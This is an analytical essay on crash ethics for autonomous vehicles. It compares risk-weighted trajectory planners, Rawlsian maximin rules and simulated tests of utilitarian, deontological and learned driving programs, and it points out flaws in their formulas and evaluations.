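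A crash simulation would also need a measure of success. Counting deaths would show only whether a virtue-trained car does well by utilitarian standards, a limitation Stenseke concedes in BridgeWorld. Cecchini and colleagues suggest having people ride in simulated AVs that follow the ADC model and judge how the cars behave. A fairer test might use both measures. It would put a virtue-trained car and a car that only brakes in the same emergencies, and ask raters who don't know which is which to judge the manoeuvres. The simulation should start well before the emergency, so that a car that slows down in time gets credit for the crashes it avoids.

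## What changes when the car weighs risks instead of certain deaths?

A car that weighs risks decides how much danger each person should bear, rather than whom to hit, as in the crashes described so far. It makes this decision many times a second, even when it is only choosing its position in the lane, as in the earlier example. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) set out to build a trajectory planner that divides this danger fairly.

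Franziska Poszler, who worked with Geisslinger on the project, says in a press release carried by Presseportal that traditional ethical theories had led to "a dead end" because in many traffic situations every option violated some principle. Using probabilities instead lets the car make finer distinctions. Krügel describes a similar idea in Google and Waymo patents for a car that compares the risks of several manoeuvres, including the risks to other road users, and can give pedestrians extra weight. The patents do not show that any car on the road works this way.

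Hard cases remain when the car weighs risks, because in an unavoidable collision some of the probabilities are close to 1. An expert group of the European Commission, whose recommendations Geisslinger follows, treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. The same formula therefore has to give acceptable results both when the car is choosing its position in the lane and when it is about to hit someone.

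### From a forecast to a risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the best-known planner of this kind. Like a typical trajectory planner, it scores many candidate trajectories and follows the one with the best score, repeating the process every tenth of a second. Before scoring, it estimates the risk each trajectory poses to every road user and sets aside those that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

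Risk is again probability multiplied by harm. For the probability, a neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user and how far they might stray from it. For the harm, the planner first calculates how much each party's velocity would change:

change in A's velocity = B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass) × relative speed

If a 1.5-tonne car collides with a 15-tonne truck, the car's velocity changes by ten-elevenths of the relative speed and the truck's by one-eleventh. An injury-risk curve fitted to US crash records then converts the change in velocity into a probability of serious injury, which is the harm score. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve.

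Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But under the harm score, two collisions with the same chance of serious injury still count equally, even if one is much more likely to kill.

### The terms of the formula

The planner scores the risks with four terms:

- mean risk = sum of everyone's risks / number of road users
- inequality = sum of the differences in risk between all pairs / number of pairs
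- greatest harm = (largest harm to anyone)^γ
- responsibility = sum of (each person's share of responsibility × their risk)

It then combines them with weights:

risk cost = w₁ × mean risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × greatest harm − w₁ × responsibility

Geisslinger and colleagues call the first term the Bayes principle. It is the utilitarian rule with the total divided by the number of people, so that busy streets do not automatically score worse. The second term is the equality principle, and the third is their version of maximin, which ignores how likely the harm is. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, scales down the harm scores because they are usually much larger than risks. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the first three principles in a cost function for a learned driving program.

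The responsibility term gives less weight to risks faced by people who create danger. If a cyclist's share of responsibility is 0.3, only 70% of the cyclist's risk is meant to count towards the mean. The planner assigns responsibility to another person when a collision would happen somewhere that person could not legally have reached. It also assigns a small share to every motor vehicle, because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger to the road. Pedestrians who know that AVs will stop might step in front of them, and the term is partly meant to discourage this. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone fleeing danger. Much the same problem led Lawlor to avoid relying on fault.

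The formula as printed also has a flaw, because it divides the mean by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of one-fifth in the mean, so anyone with a responsibility above 0.2 has a negative weight overall. Together, the two terms would then reward the car for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the shared weight w₁ prevents this, but that is true only if both terms are divided by the same number.

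The maximum acceptable risk is a soft constraint: the car may exceed it only if every available trajectory does. Geisslinger demonstrates the limit's effect with a self-driving car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the planner's penalty for driving slowly outweighs the added risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. In an unavoidable collision, every trajectory is likely to exceed the limit. The planner then ignores comfort and travel time and minimises only the risk cost, so what the car hits depends on the four terms.

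### A worked example

Suppose a car must choose between two manoeuvres, each of which endangers two people. With manoeuvre A, each person has a 0.1 probability of being hit, and the harm is 0.9 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. With manoeuvre B, each person has a 0.5 probability of being hit and a harm of 0.3.

| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to first person | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
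| Risk to second person | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Mean risk | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Difference in risk | 0.07 | 0 |
| Greatest harm | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A car that minimises mean risk picks A, while one that minimises either inequality or the greatest harm picks B, even though B's total risk is nearly three times as high (0.30 against 0.11).

B is also worse for each person, because it raises the first person's chance of a serious injury from 9% to 15% and the second person's from 2% to 15%. Equality favours B only because B makes them equally badly off, which philosophers call "levelling down". The case for maximin is a little stronger. If the first person's injury in A would probably be fatal and the injuries in B would be broken bones, many people would prefer B. But that preference justifies measuring harm more finely rather than ignoring probability.

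The result of the combined formula depends on both γ and the weights. Geisslinger used average weights from an online survey, which were 0.53 for mean risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. With those weights and γ = 1, A's total is 0.353 and B's is 0.185, so the car picks B, the option with the lower total. Once γ rises above about 20, the car picks A. Geisslinger chose γ to bring the average maximin term into the same range as the other terms, but in a case like this γ also affects who gets hurt.

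### Do the principles conflict?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner soon after its publication. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the criticism is that the planner takes some established principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

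The worked example confirms the second point, and Geisslinger doesn't deny it. The thesis gives a counterexample to using each principle alone. Under equality, the car would choose certain and maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats both alike. Under maximin, it would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance for each person of a harm of 1.0, though the second option has the lower total risk. Minimising mean risk can leave one person with all the danger when the two could have shared it at slightly greater total risk. Geisslinger concludes that a planner should combine the principles so that each limits the faults of the others.

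Whether that works depends on the weights. Suppose the car could raise the safest person's risk by 0.01 without helping anyone. With two people, this adds 0.005 to the mean risk and reduces the difference between their risks by 0.01. With equal weights on the two terms, as in the 2022 simulations, the rule favors doing this. With the survey weights it does not, because 0.53 × 0.005 is more than 0.12 × 0.01. For any number of people, the rule never favors such pointless harm if the weight on mean risk is at least twice the weight on equality, so a designer who wants an equality term should set the weights this way.

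A weighted sum still doesn't explain why equality should count for 12% rather than 5% or 30%. A utilitarian would set that weight to zero. The mixture may be a reasonable compromise when people disagree about ethics, but it needs its own defence.

### Leben's algorithm and Keeling's objections

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), in which Leben first set out his proposal, contains a different version of maximin. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre. It finds the lowest chance for each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre where that chance is highest. If manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, a refinement economists call leximin.

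Unlike Geisslinger's maximin term, this rule accounts for how likely a collision is, so the two can favour different manoeuvres. If every serious injury in the worked example were fatal, the lowest chance of survival would be 91% with manoeuvre A and 85% with manoeuvre B. Leben's car would pick A, whereas a car that minimised the greatest harm would pick B.

In his later book, Leben supports the Rawlsian bargaining argument, outlined earlier, by describing moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested people. He thinks engineers should judge an algorithm by how well it solves that problem.

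Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the proposal, partly on the grounds that it gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. Suppose the car must hit either one person, who would certainly die, or five people, who would each have a 1% chance of survival. The lowest chance of survival is 0% if it hits the one and 1% if it hits the five, so Leben's car hits the five. The expected number of deaths is then 4.95 instead of 1. If the five had no chance of survival, the lowest figures would tie, and the next-lowest would favour hitting the one. Raising each of the five people's chances from 0% to 1% therefore makes the car hit them instead of the one.

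Self-interested people seem unlikely to agree to this. By Gogoll and Müller's reasoning, they would compare a 17% chance of dying if the car hit the one person with an 82.5% chance if it hit the five. Rawls can reply that people in his bargaining position do not know the odds of ending up in each role. Leben cannot use that reply as easily, because he assumes those odds are equal when he explains why people would also care about the next-lowest figure.

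Keeling also questions applying Rawls's theory to crashes. Rawls's bargainers divide "primary goods", such as rights and income, which everyone wants whatever their other aims. Survival may be a primary good, but a probability of survival is less clearly one. The bargainers are choosing between gambles, and maximin is a poor rule for that. Keeling appeals to continuity, a standard axiom of rational choice, which implies that even a terrible outcome can be worth risking if its probability is low enough.

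The economist John Harsanyi had made a similar point against Rawls in the 1970s. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight with a very small risk of a fatal crash. Anyone who followed maximin would have to stay in New York, however safe the flight. This objection is strongest against Geisslinger's version, which ignores probability.

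Leben could soften the first objection by treating survival chances within, say, five percentage points as equal. His car would then hit the one person instead of the five. Such a margin seems sensible anyway, since no car can estimate survival to within one percentage point. But the car would still hit five people who each had a 6% chance of surviving if hit, to spare one person who had none.

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

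Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, and others are handmade to be dangerous. CommonRoad scenarios are much harder than normal driving. The winning programs in the two phases of a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% and 50% of their scenarios. Other road users follow fixed paths whatever the AV does, so the team could not meaningfully test the responsibility term.

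The 2022 study gave the three remaining principles equal weights. It compared this mixed planner with a selfish one that minimised only the AV's own risk and a standard one with no risk term. The mixed planner exposed the AV to about the same risk as the selfish one, but imposed much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger's thesis repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tested each principle separately. The table gives the total harm scores for all simulated collisions.

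| What the planner minimises | AV | All others | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Mix of the three principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| AV's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Inequality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

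Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut harm to others by 60% compared with the planner that had no risk term, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. Total harm was only 2% lower with the mixed planner than with the selfish one. The two differed mainly in who was hurt, with the mixed planner causing 56% less harm to pedestrians and cyclists and 6% more to the AV.

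Minimising inequality gave pedestrians and cyclists the best protection. But compared with minimising mean risk, it raised harm to the AV by 58% and barely changed total harm to everyone else, which looks like levelling down. Minimising the greatest harm did little better than ignoring risk. Although it is meant to protect whoever would be hurt most, it left pedestrians and cyclists worse off than the selfish planner did. A likely explanation is that a planner that ignores probability steers away from severe but unlikely collisions and into more likely ones.

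The small differences in total harm mean little, because a single collision can add up to 1 to the total. One crash could account for the whole gap between the mixed planner and either the selfish planner or the one that minimised mean risk. The planner that minimised mean risk unsurprisingly had the lowest total, since it was built to reduce something close to total harm.

Adding a limit on acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the mixed planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop about ten times the difference between the mixed and selfish planners. With a stricter limit of one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the fixed paths of the other vehicles, which will run into an AV that slows down or stops. Real drivers would usually brake, so a strict limit might do better on real roads than it did here.

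### Whose view of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates all risks from the AV's own point of view. An AV that overtakes a slower car and cuts in from its blind spot may know exactly where both vehicles are going, but the other driver doesn't and may react badly. The two sides can also differ in how badly a collision would hurt them. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the planner ignores both differences. It does leave out how well other people can predict the AV, but its harm formula distinguishes a light vehicle from a heavy one and a cyclist from a car occupant.

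Their planner calculates two risks for each possible collision, one from the AV's perspective and one from the other road user's. An "egoistic" planner minimises the first, an "altruistic" planner the second, and a "collective" planner their average. All three also try to keep the AV on its route and at its target speed.

The team ran the planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US highway. No suitable model of what other drivers expect from an AV was available, so the team set the uncertainty about those expectations by hand to low, moderate or high. The collective planner exposed the AV to 7.45% to 8.71% more risk than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%.

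In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. Across the T-junction scenarios, the collective car still travelled nearly as far, averaging 51.7 to 52.0 m per scenario compared with 52.3 m for the egoistic car. When lanes merged, the collective car took a narrow gap if other drivers could predict its path well, and a wider gap further back if they could not.

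The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the AV in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. This suggests that beyond a certain point, a car does little more to protect others by taking on more risk itself. The altruistic planner's result is more informative than the collective planner's success, which is partly due to the collective planner minimising the same combined risk that the team used to compare the planners. Participants in one of Krügel's surveys accepted some risk to themselves for the sake of others.

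These percentages are changes in calculated risk, not in injuries, and they come from ordinary turning, merging and highway driving, so they do not show what a collective planner would do in an unavoidable collision. The other road users also followed fixed paths, as in Geisslinger's simulations. On a real road, a driver who saw the AV waiting at a junction might slow down to let it go first, or might come to expect that it will always give way and so drive more aggressively around it.

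## Which rule does least harm in simulation?

Utilitarian cars usually score best when researchers compare moral rules in simulation, but most of these comparisons score the cars with the same formula that the utilitarian car minimises, or a similar one. Only one published crash simulation appears to compare moral rules by the number of people killed. Kumfer and Burgess ran it in 2015, and the master's thesis *An interdisciplinary case for mandatory utilitarian ethics settings in autonomous vehicles* (Sell, 2023) reports the results.

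Tests on CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios, come closest to counting injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues score harm from 0 to 1, based on the probability of a serious injury, so a total of 15 means roughly 15 serious injuries. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) also reports total harm in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. An LSTM is a neural network that learns from sequences, such as a vehicle's recent positions. The other studies report calculated risks, invented scores or only what each car did.

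| Study | Scenarios | Rules compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumfer and Burgess, reported by Sell | 100,000 simulated dilemmas | Utilitarian, respect for persons, egoist, virtue ethics | Deaths | Utilitarian lowest; respect for persons 2.88 times as many, virtue ethics 7.36 times |
| Porav and Newman | Half a second before impact at 20 m/s | Add up risks, count people, brake straight | Estimated risk to pedestrians | 1.1%, 2.5% and 5.4% |
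| Geisslinger's thesis | 2,000 from CommonRoad | Six planners, five of which consider risk | Estimated serious injuries | Mean risk 14.90, mixed 15.21, selfish 15.54, no risk term 28.68 |
| *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* | 2,000 from CommonRoad | Original and revised planner | Harm score | 22.34 and 18.16 |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | 683 from CommonRoad | Egoistic, altruistic, collective | Calculated risk | Collective planner cut others' risk by 8–22% and raised the AV's by 7–9%, compared with egoistic |
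| Millan Blanquel | Four dilemmas | Five moral theories | Manoeuvre chosen | Same choice in two, split in two |
| Pickering and Burnham | 15 cases for each number of occupants | Utilitarian, keep course | Invented cost | 1,096 and 1,406 with one occupant; 1,531 and 2,150 with two |
| Mbrice and colleagues | 200 dilemmas | Utilitarian, Kantian | Agreement with each theory's label | Keeping course matches the utilitarian label in 60 |

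### The one count of deaths

Kumfer and Burgess ran ten rounds of 10,000 simulations in MATLAB. According to Sell, they based people's chances of survival on factors such as age and sex. Cars following the utilitarian rule killed the fewest people, causing 5.97% of all deaths. A rule of respect for persons, which Sell calls mostly deontological and altruistic, came next, followed by an egoist rule and then virtue ethics. If these were the only four rules, the egoist cars must have killed about 5.5 times as many people as the utilitarian ones.

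This study is an exception to the earlier statement that nobody has published death figures for a car following a virtue-ethics rule. It is weak evidence against virtue ethics because Sell groups that setting with the egoist one as "more self-centered", which is an odd description of a good driver. If a designer assumed that a good driver accepts danger rather than passing it on to others, the car would behave more like one following the rule of respect for persons.

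The car also carried only one occupant, so sacrificing everyone inside it would kill at most one person. According to Sell, respect for persons ranked second because it let the car risk that occupant. With four people in the car, taking the same risk could have killed more people than it saved.

A car built to minimise deaths predictably causes the fewest. How many fewer it causes than cars following other rules is more informative, but this depends on how many people the simulation puts in each path. If every dilemma had one person in each path, counting lives would not favour either path, and the car could reduce deaths only by hitting the person more likely to survive.

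Sell uses the results to argue for mandatory utilitarian settings, and suggests that the choice of setting could mean "a difference of millions of lives saved or lost" worldwide. The ratios cannot support that estimate because they do not measure how often dilemmas occur. The true rate is unknown, but at the earlier illustrative rate of 1,000 dilemmas a year, a rule that saved one extra life in each would take 1,000 years to save a million people.

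### Five agents in four dilemmas

Millan Blanquel tested five programs, or agents, in a MATLAB driving simulation. Two were the Kantian and altruist agents described earlier. The others were a utilitarian agent, an egoist agent that favours its passengers, and a "distributive justice" agent based on Rawls. The car travelled at 14 m/s (50 km/h) on a four-lane road. It first tried to brake, and if it could not stop in time, the agent chose whether to steer left, steer right or keep course.

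| Scenario | Passengers | Utilitarian and egoist | Kantian, altruist and distributive justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: pedestrian ahead, left lane empty | 2 | Steer into the empty lane | Steer into the empty lane |
| II: pedestrian ahead, another on the right, oncoming lorry on the left | 2 | Hit the pedestrian ahead | Hit the lorry |
| IIIA: two pedestrians ahead, parked car on the right, oncoming lorry on the left | 1 | Hit the parked car | Hit the parked car |
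| IIIB: as IIIA, but with one pedestrian | 2 | Hit the pedestrian | Hit the parked car |

(The thesis also gives one passenger for scenario II in a table, but its text and the agents' logs imply two.)

The agents agree in scenario I because the collision is avoidable. In IIIA, both agents protect the two pedestrians, the utilitarian because they outnumber the passenger and the egoist because Millan Blanquel built in a legal limit that forbids harming two or more people to save one. Neither reason applies in II and IIIB, where both agents protect the passengers.

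Some of the disagreement is about facts. In scenario II, the distributive justice agent counts the pedestrian and both passengers as affected if the car keeps course, but only the passengers if it steers into the lorry, so it steers into the lorry. The utilitarian agent counts only the pedestrian as harmed if the car keeps course, which is more realistic, since a car's occupants are in little danger when it hits someone on foot. If the distributive justice agent had counted the same way, keeping course would have affected one person instead of three.

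The thesis does not measure how badly anyone is hurt. Each agent calculates a "severity score", but the scores are on different scales, so a higher score from one agent than another doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. For the same right turn in scenario I, the utilitarian agent's score is 0.012, the Kantian and altruist agents' is 0.327, and the distributive justice agent's is 2.327, which is 0.327 plus 2 for the passengers.

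The scores are also unreliable measures of danger within a single agent. They include a value for each type of crash, based on how many deaths that type causes in US statistics, so a type that is very dangerous but rare can get a low value. The thesis's table gives a head-on collision 0.010, slightly less than the 0.012 for hitting a parked car. In the agents' logs, however, the value for a head-on collision is 0.072, which is the table's value for a rear-end collision. In scenario IIIA, the utilitarian agent's scores are 0.322 for the lorry and 0.277 for the parked car. With the table's value for a head-on collision, the lorry's score would fall to 0.260, and the agent would have steered into the lorry.

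The injury-risk curves that Porav and Newman used give a rough measure of harm that does not depend on any of the agents. In scenario IIIB, the pedestrian has an 8.6% risk of death if the car does not slow down before the impact. If the car instead hits a parked car of the same weight, it loses about half its speed, and each of its two passengers has a risk of about 0.24%, or about 0.5% in total. The utilitarian agent still chooses to hit the pedestrian, which causes about 18 times as many expected deaths, because it compares the number of passengers with the number of people outside.

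In scenario II, the utilitarian agent does better. If the lorry weighs ten times as much as the car and approaches at 4 m/s, as in the simulation, each passenger has a 7% risk, for a total of 14%, compared with 8.6% for the pedestrian. Over all four scenarios, the utilitarian agent causes about 0.17 expected deaths and the Kantian agent about 0.15. These estimates are too rough to show that the Kantian agent is safer, but they do show that a program called utilitarian doesn't necessarily minimise harm.

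Some of these collisions may also have been avoidable. In the printed starting positions, the pedestrian is more than 13 m in front of the car's bumper. A car travelling at 14 m/s would stop in just over 12 m if it braked immediately at 8 m/s².

### A contest the utilitarian car cannot lose

Pickering and Burnham compared their harm-minimising car with one that always keeps course towards the barrier. They tested initial speeds of 12, 16 and 20 m/s with zero to four pedestrians on the other path, giving 15 cases for each number of occupants. For each rule, they added up the costs of the resulting collisions.

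The original calculation of the cost of hitting the barrier at 20 m/s had two numbers swapped. The table shows the totals before and after correcting that mistake, and how much of the difference comes from the three cases with no pedestrians on the other path.

| Occupants | Figures | Utilitarian | Keep course | Difference | Part from empty-path cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Printed | 1,096 | 1,406 | 310 | 281 (91%) |
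| One | Corrected | 1,346 | 1,822 | 476 | 364 (76%) |
| Two | Printed | 1,531 | 2,150 | 619 | 430 (70%) |
| Two | Corrected | 2,386 | 4,368 | 1,982 | 874 (44%) |

When the other path is empty, the car in this model can avoid the collision by steering onto that path. These cases are a fair criticism of a rule against ever changing course, but not of the other deontological rules, most of which would let the car steer into an empty lane. They also do not help answer the harder question of whom to hit.

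The utilitarian car, which minimises cost, would have had the lower total whatever the numbers were, provided that its decisions and the totals used the same numbers. In each case, it picks the collision with the lower cost, while the other car always hits the barrier, so the utilitarian car's total cannot be higher. This is why it has the lower total with both the printed and the corrected figures.

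The totals also depend almost entirely on the fastest cases, because the cost rises steeply with severity. With two occupants and the corrected figures, the five cases at 20 m/s account for 96% of the difference between the rules, and the ten slower cases account for the other 4%.

A better test is to let the car decide with one measure of harm and then score the result with another, such as the injury-risk curves. Scored this way with two occupants, the corrected utilitarian car causes 1.75 expected deaths over the 15 cases, while the car that keeps course causes 1.15. With one occupant, the figures are 0.62 and 0.57. So the car that keeps course does less harm by this measure, even though it hits the barrier needlessly in three cases.

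The result reverses because the curves favour hitting the barrier at 20 m/s, while the corrected cost formula favours hitting the pedestrians, as the earlier worked example showed. If the utilitarian car used the curves to decide, it would hit the barrier whenever anyone was on the other path. The two rules would then differ only in the three cases where that path is empty.

Porav and Newman do not make clear whether the formula for occupants gives the risk of death or of severe injury. If it gives the risk of severe injury, fewer occupants would die than in this calculation, and keeping course would look even better. These totals are rough, but a result that reverses under another plausible measure of harm is weak evidence for either rule.

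### The layout decides how keeping course does

Pickering and Burnham always put the barrier in front of the car and the pedestrians to the side, so keeping course protects the pedestrians. Millan Blanquel put pedestrians straight ahead, where a car that kept course would hit them.

Pickering and Burnham acknowledge that the starting lane matters when the car is empty. An empty car that keeps course has a total cost of zero if the barrier is ahead, but it hits the pedestrians if it starts in the other lane. Swapping the lanes also changes the comparison when the car is occupied. The utilitarian car's total stays the same because the same two collisions are possible, but a car that keeps course now has a total of 2,526, however many people it carries.

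| Occupants | Utilitarian (corrected) | Keep course, barrier ahead | Keep course, pedestrians ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,526 |
| One | 1,346 | 1,822 | 2,526 |
| Two | 2,386 | 4,368 | 2,526 |

With two occupants, keeping course does 83% more harm than the utilitarian rule in the original layout, but only 6% more after the swap. With one occupant, the swap raises the difference from 35% to 88%. The rule, the speeds and the formula for harm are the same in both layouts.

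The same problem affects the 200 dilemmas that Mbrice and colleagues wrote. The utilitarian label, which marks the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties, is "maintain course" in 60 of them, "swerve left" in 100 and "swerve right" in 40. A car that always kept course would therefore match the label 30% of the time, and one that always swerved left would match it 50% of the time, even though always swerving left is not a moral rule. If the team had written more dilemmas in which keeping course caused the fewest casualties, keeping course would have scored higher.

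These percentages also do not measure how many people a car would hurt. A car that hits two pedestrians instead of one gets the same mark as a car that hits ten instead of none. The label ignores casualties among the passengers, so a car could match it every time by driving into walls. The Kantian label is "maintain course" in every dilemma, so a car that never steered would score perfectly by that standard but poorly by the other.

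How much harm a rule does on real roads depends heavily on how often the space beside an obstacle is empty, contains a person or contains a barrier. No study in the table takes these proportions from records of unavoidable collisions. Until a study does, simulations can show how a rule behaves in a particular layout, but their averages over invented layouts cannot be used to forecast casualties.

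### Better evidence from planners

The CommonRoad tests have some advantages over the staged dilemmas. They use many more situations than Millan Blanquel or Pickering and Burnham did, including some from real traffic. Because the car keeps replanning, the results also reflect any collisions it avoids, whereas a staged dilemma starts once a collision is unavoidable.

In Geisslinger's thesis, the planners that minimised inequality or the greatest harm were not designed to minimise total harm, so a high total doesn't mean that they failed at their own task. The results still show how much total harm following those principles would cause. The planner that minimised the greatest harm also protected pedestrians and cyclists poorly, as noted earlier, which is stronger evidence against it than a high total.

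Technical changes can matter more than the choice between the better ethical rules. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, the revised planner reduced harm to the AV from 11.50 to 9.86 and harm to third parties from 10.84 to 8.30, a 19% drop in total harm. In Geisslinger's thesis, total harm differed by only 4% between the selfish planner and the one that minimised mean risk. The two studies' totals are not directly comparable, and neither study gives a margin of error. But it is plausible that a car would often do more good by better predicting other people's movements than by weighing their risks differently.

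Neither study reports unavoidable collisions separately, so neither shows which rule is best once a collision is certain. A planner can have low total harm because it gets into fewer emergencies, even if it handles each one badly. Total harm is still the right measure for road safety as a whole.

### How to make the comparison fairer

A fairer simulation would give every car the same emergencies, sensors and possible manoeuvres, and calculate injuries with a model that none of the cars used to make decisions. It would report deaths and serious injuries separately for passengers, other drivers and pedestrians, because two rules with the same total can hurt different people. It should also test each layout with the car starting in each lane, and report cases with an empty escape path in a separate table.

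The simulation should also include errors in the car's perception and predictions. Millan Blanquel assumed that the car knew its surroundings exactly, and Pickering and Burnham's car predicts the consequences of each collision with the same model that scores them. Both choices favour rules that need detailed predictions. On a real road, a car that miscounted pedestrians or misjudged a barrier could lose the advantage of minimising harm, while those mistakes would not affect a car that simply braked. Simulating the errors could show how large they have to be before braking does better.

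Even then, counting casualties per crash would leave out Nyholm's (2018) point that passenger-protecting cars might persuade more people to give up driving. As a rough estimate, if self-driving cars cut the roughly 39,000 traffic deaths a year in the United States by 95%, in line with Waymo's figures for serious crashes, moving another 3% of driving to them would prevent about 1,100 deaths a year. A rule that spared one extra person in each of 1,000 dilemmas worldwide would save slightly fewer. Nobody knows whether a passenger-protecting rule would increase use by that much, but such a rule could save more lives overall even if it did worse in every simulated dilemma.

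## Does adding machine learning improve the rules?

With machine learning, a program can learn to drive under a cost function that a person wrote, learn a manoeuvre that a fixed formula then checks, or learn the rule itself from people's judgements. In simulation, learning has usually reduced risk when people supplied the rule, although the cars that used learning often had options that the comparison cars lacked. When Mbrice and colleagues trained a program on human feedback, it matched their utilitarian standard less often than a few lines of ordinary code would have.

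### A learned planner with an ethical cost

In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (later retitled *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*), Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving program with Geisslinger's cost function. Geisslinger's planner scores many candidate paths, while their program directly chooses a target: how far to move sideways, what speed to reach, and how long to take, up to two seconds. Conventional software then draws a smooth path to that target and steers the car along it.

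The program learned by reinforcement learning. It earned points for making progress and keeping to a set speed, and 25 points for arriving. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Li and Okhrin kept the ethical cost separate from these points. It gives equal weight to mean risk, inequality and greatest harm, and the program has to keep it below a limit:

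maximise expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

This is called safe reinforcement learning. During training, the algorithm turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty, λ, as it goes:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected total cost − limit)

λ rises while the cost is above the limit, making the program give up more speed and progress to reduce risk, and falls when the cost is below it. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable level of risk, not an exchange rate between risk and speed. But the limit applies to the average over many drives, so unlike the constraints of Gerdes and Thornton, it does not rule out any particular manoeuvre.

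Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the cost was close to zero for most of the training. Li and Okhrin dealt with this by making the program replay moments more often when its predictions of reward or cost had been further off.

They trained the program in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risks under the strictest of their three limits.

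| Program | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Full program, ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Full program, selfish cost (AV's risk only) | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost, without the extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Ethical cost, without memory of earlier moments | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |

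Compared with the program with no risk cost, the full program with the ethical cost imposed 82% less risk on others. The selfish version imposed 75% less, even though its cost covered only risk to the AV. In Geisslinger's simulations, most of the benefit also came from considering risk at all.

Li and Okhrin also conclude that protecting others makes the AV itself safer, since the ethical version had the lower risk in both columns. This is plausible because a collision usually hurts both sides, but the evidence is mixed. With the loosest limit, the selfish version put the AV at less risk (0.025 against 0.031). The two costs are on different scales, so the same limit is not equally strict for both. The results also varied widely (the best figure for others is 0.071 ± 0.074), so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

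Without the extra replay, the program with a limit did no better than the one that subtracted the cost from its reward. A program seems to need plenty of experience of danger before it can learn to keep danger within a limit.

Every program in the table has a learned policy. Li and Okhrin did not run Geisslinger's planner, or any other planner without a learned policy, on the same scenes. Their results are good evidence that an ethical cost improves a learned policy, but they do not show that learning improves an ethical planner. Li and Okhrin also measured risk with the formula they used in training, which favours the programs trained on it.

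The scenes come from everyday traffic. In one, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming vehicles. The full ethical program stays behind the cyclist, while the others try to squeeze past. In another, the car has right of way but a vehicle turns into its path. The programs without the risk cost or without extra replay both hit that vehicle, while the full program slows down and lets it in. The study supports the idea that a car can apply an ethical cost early enough to avoid having to choose between victims. It reveals little about how to make that choice, because these collisions were avoidable.

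### Learning or extra options?

Porav and Newman's learned programs did better than a car that could only brake in a straight line. But the programs could also steer, and a car that steered by a simple fixed rule might have beaten the braking car too.

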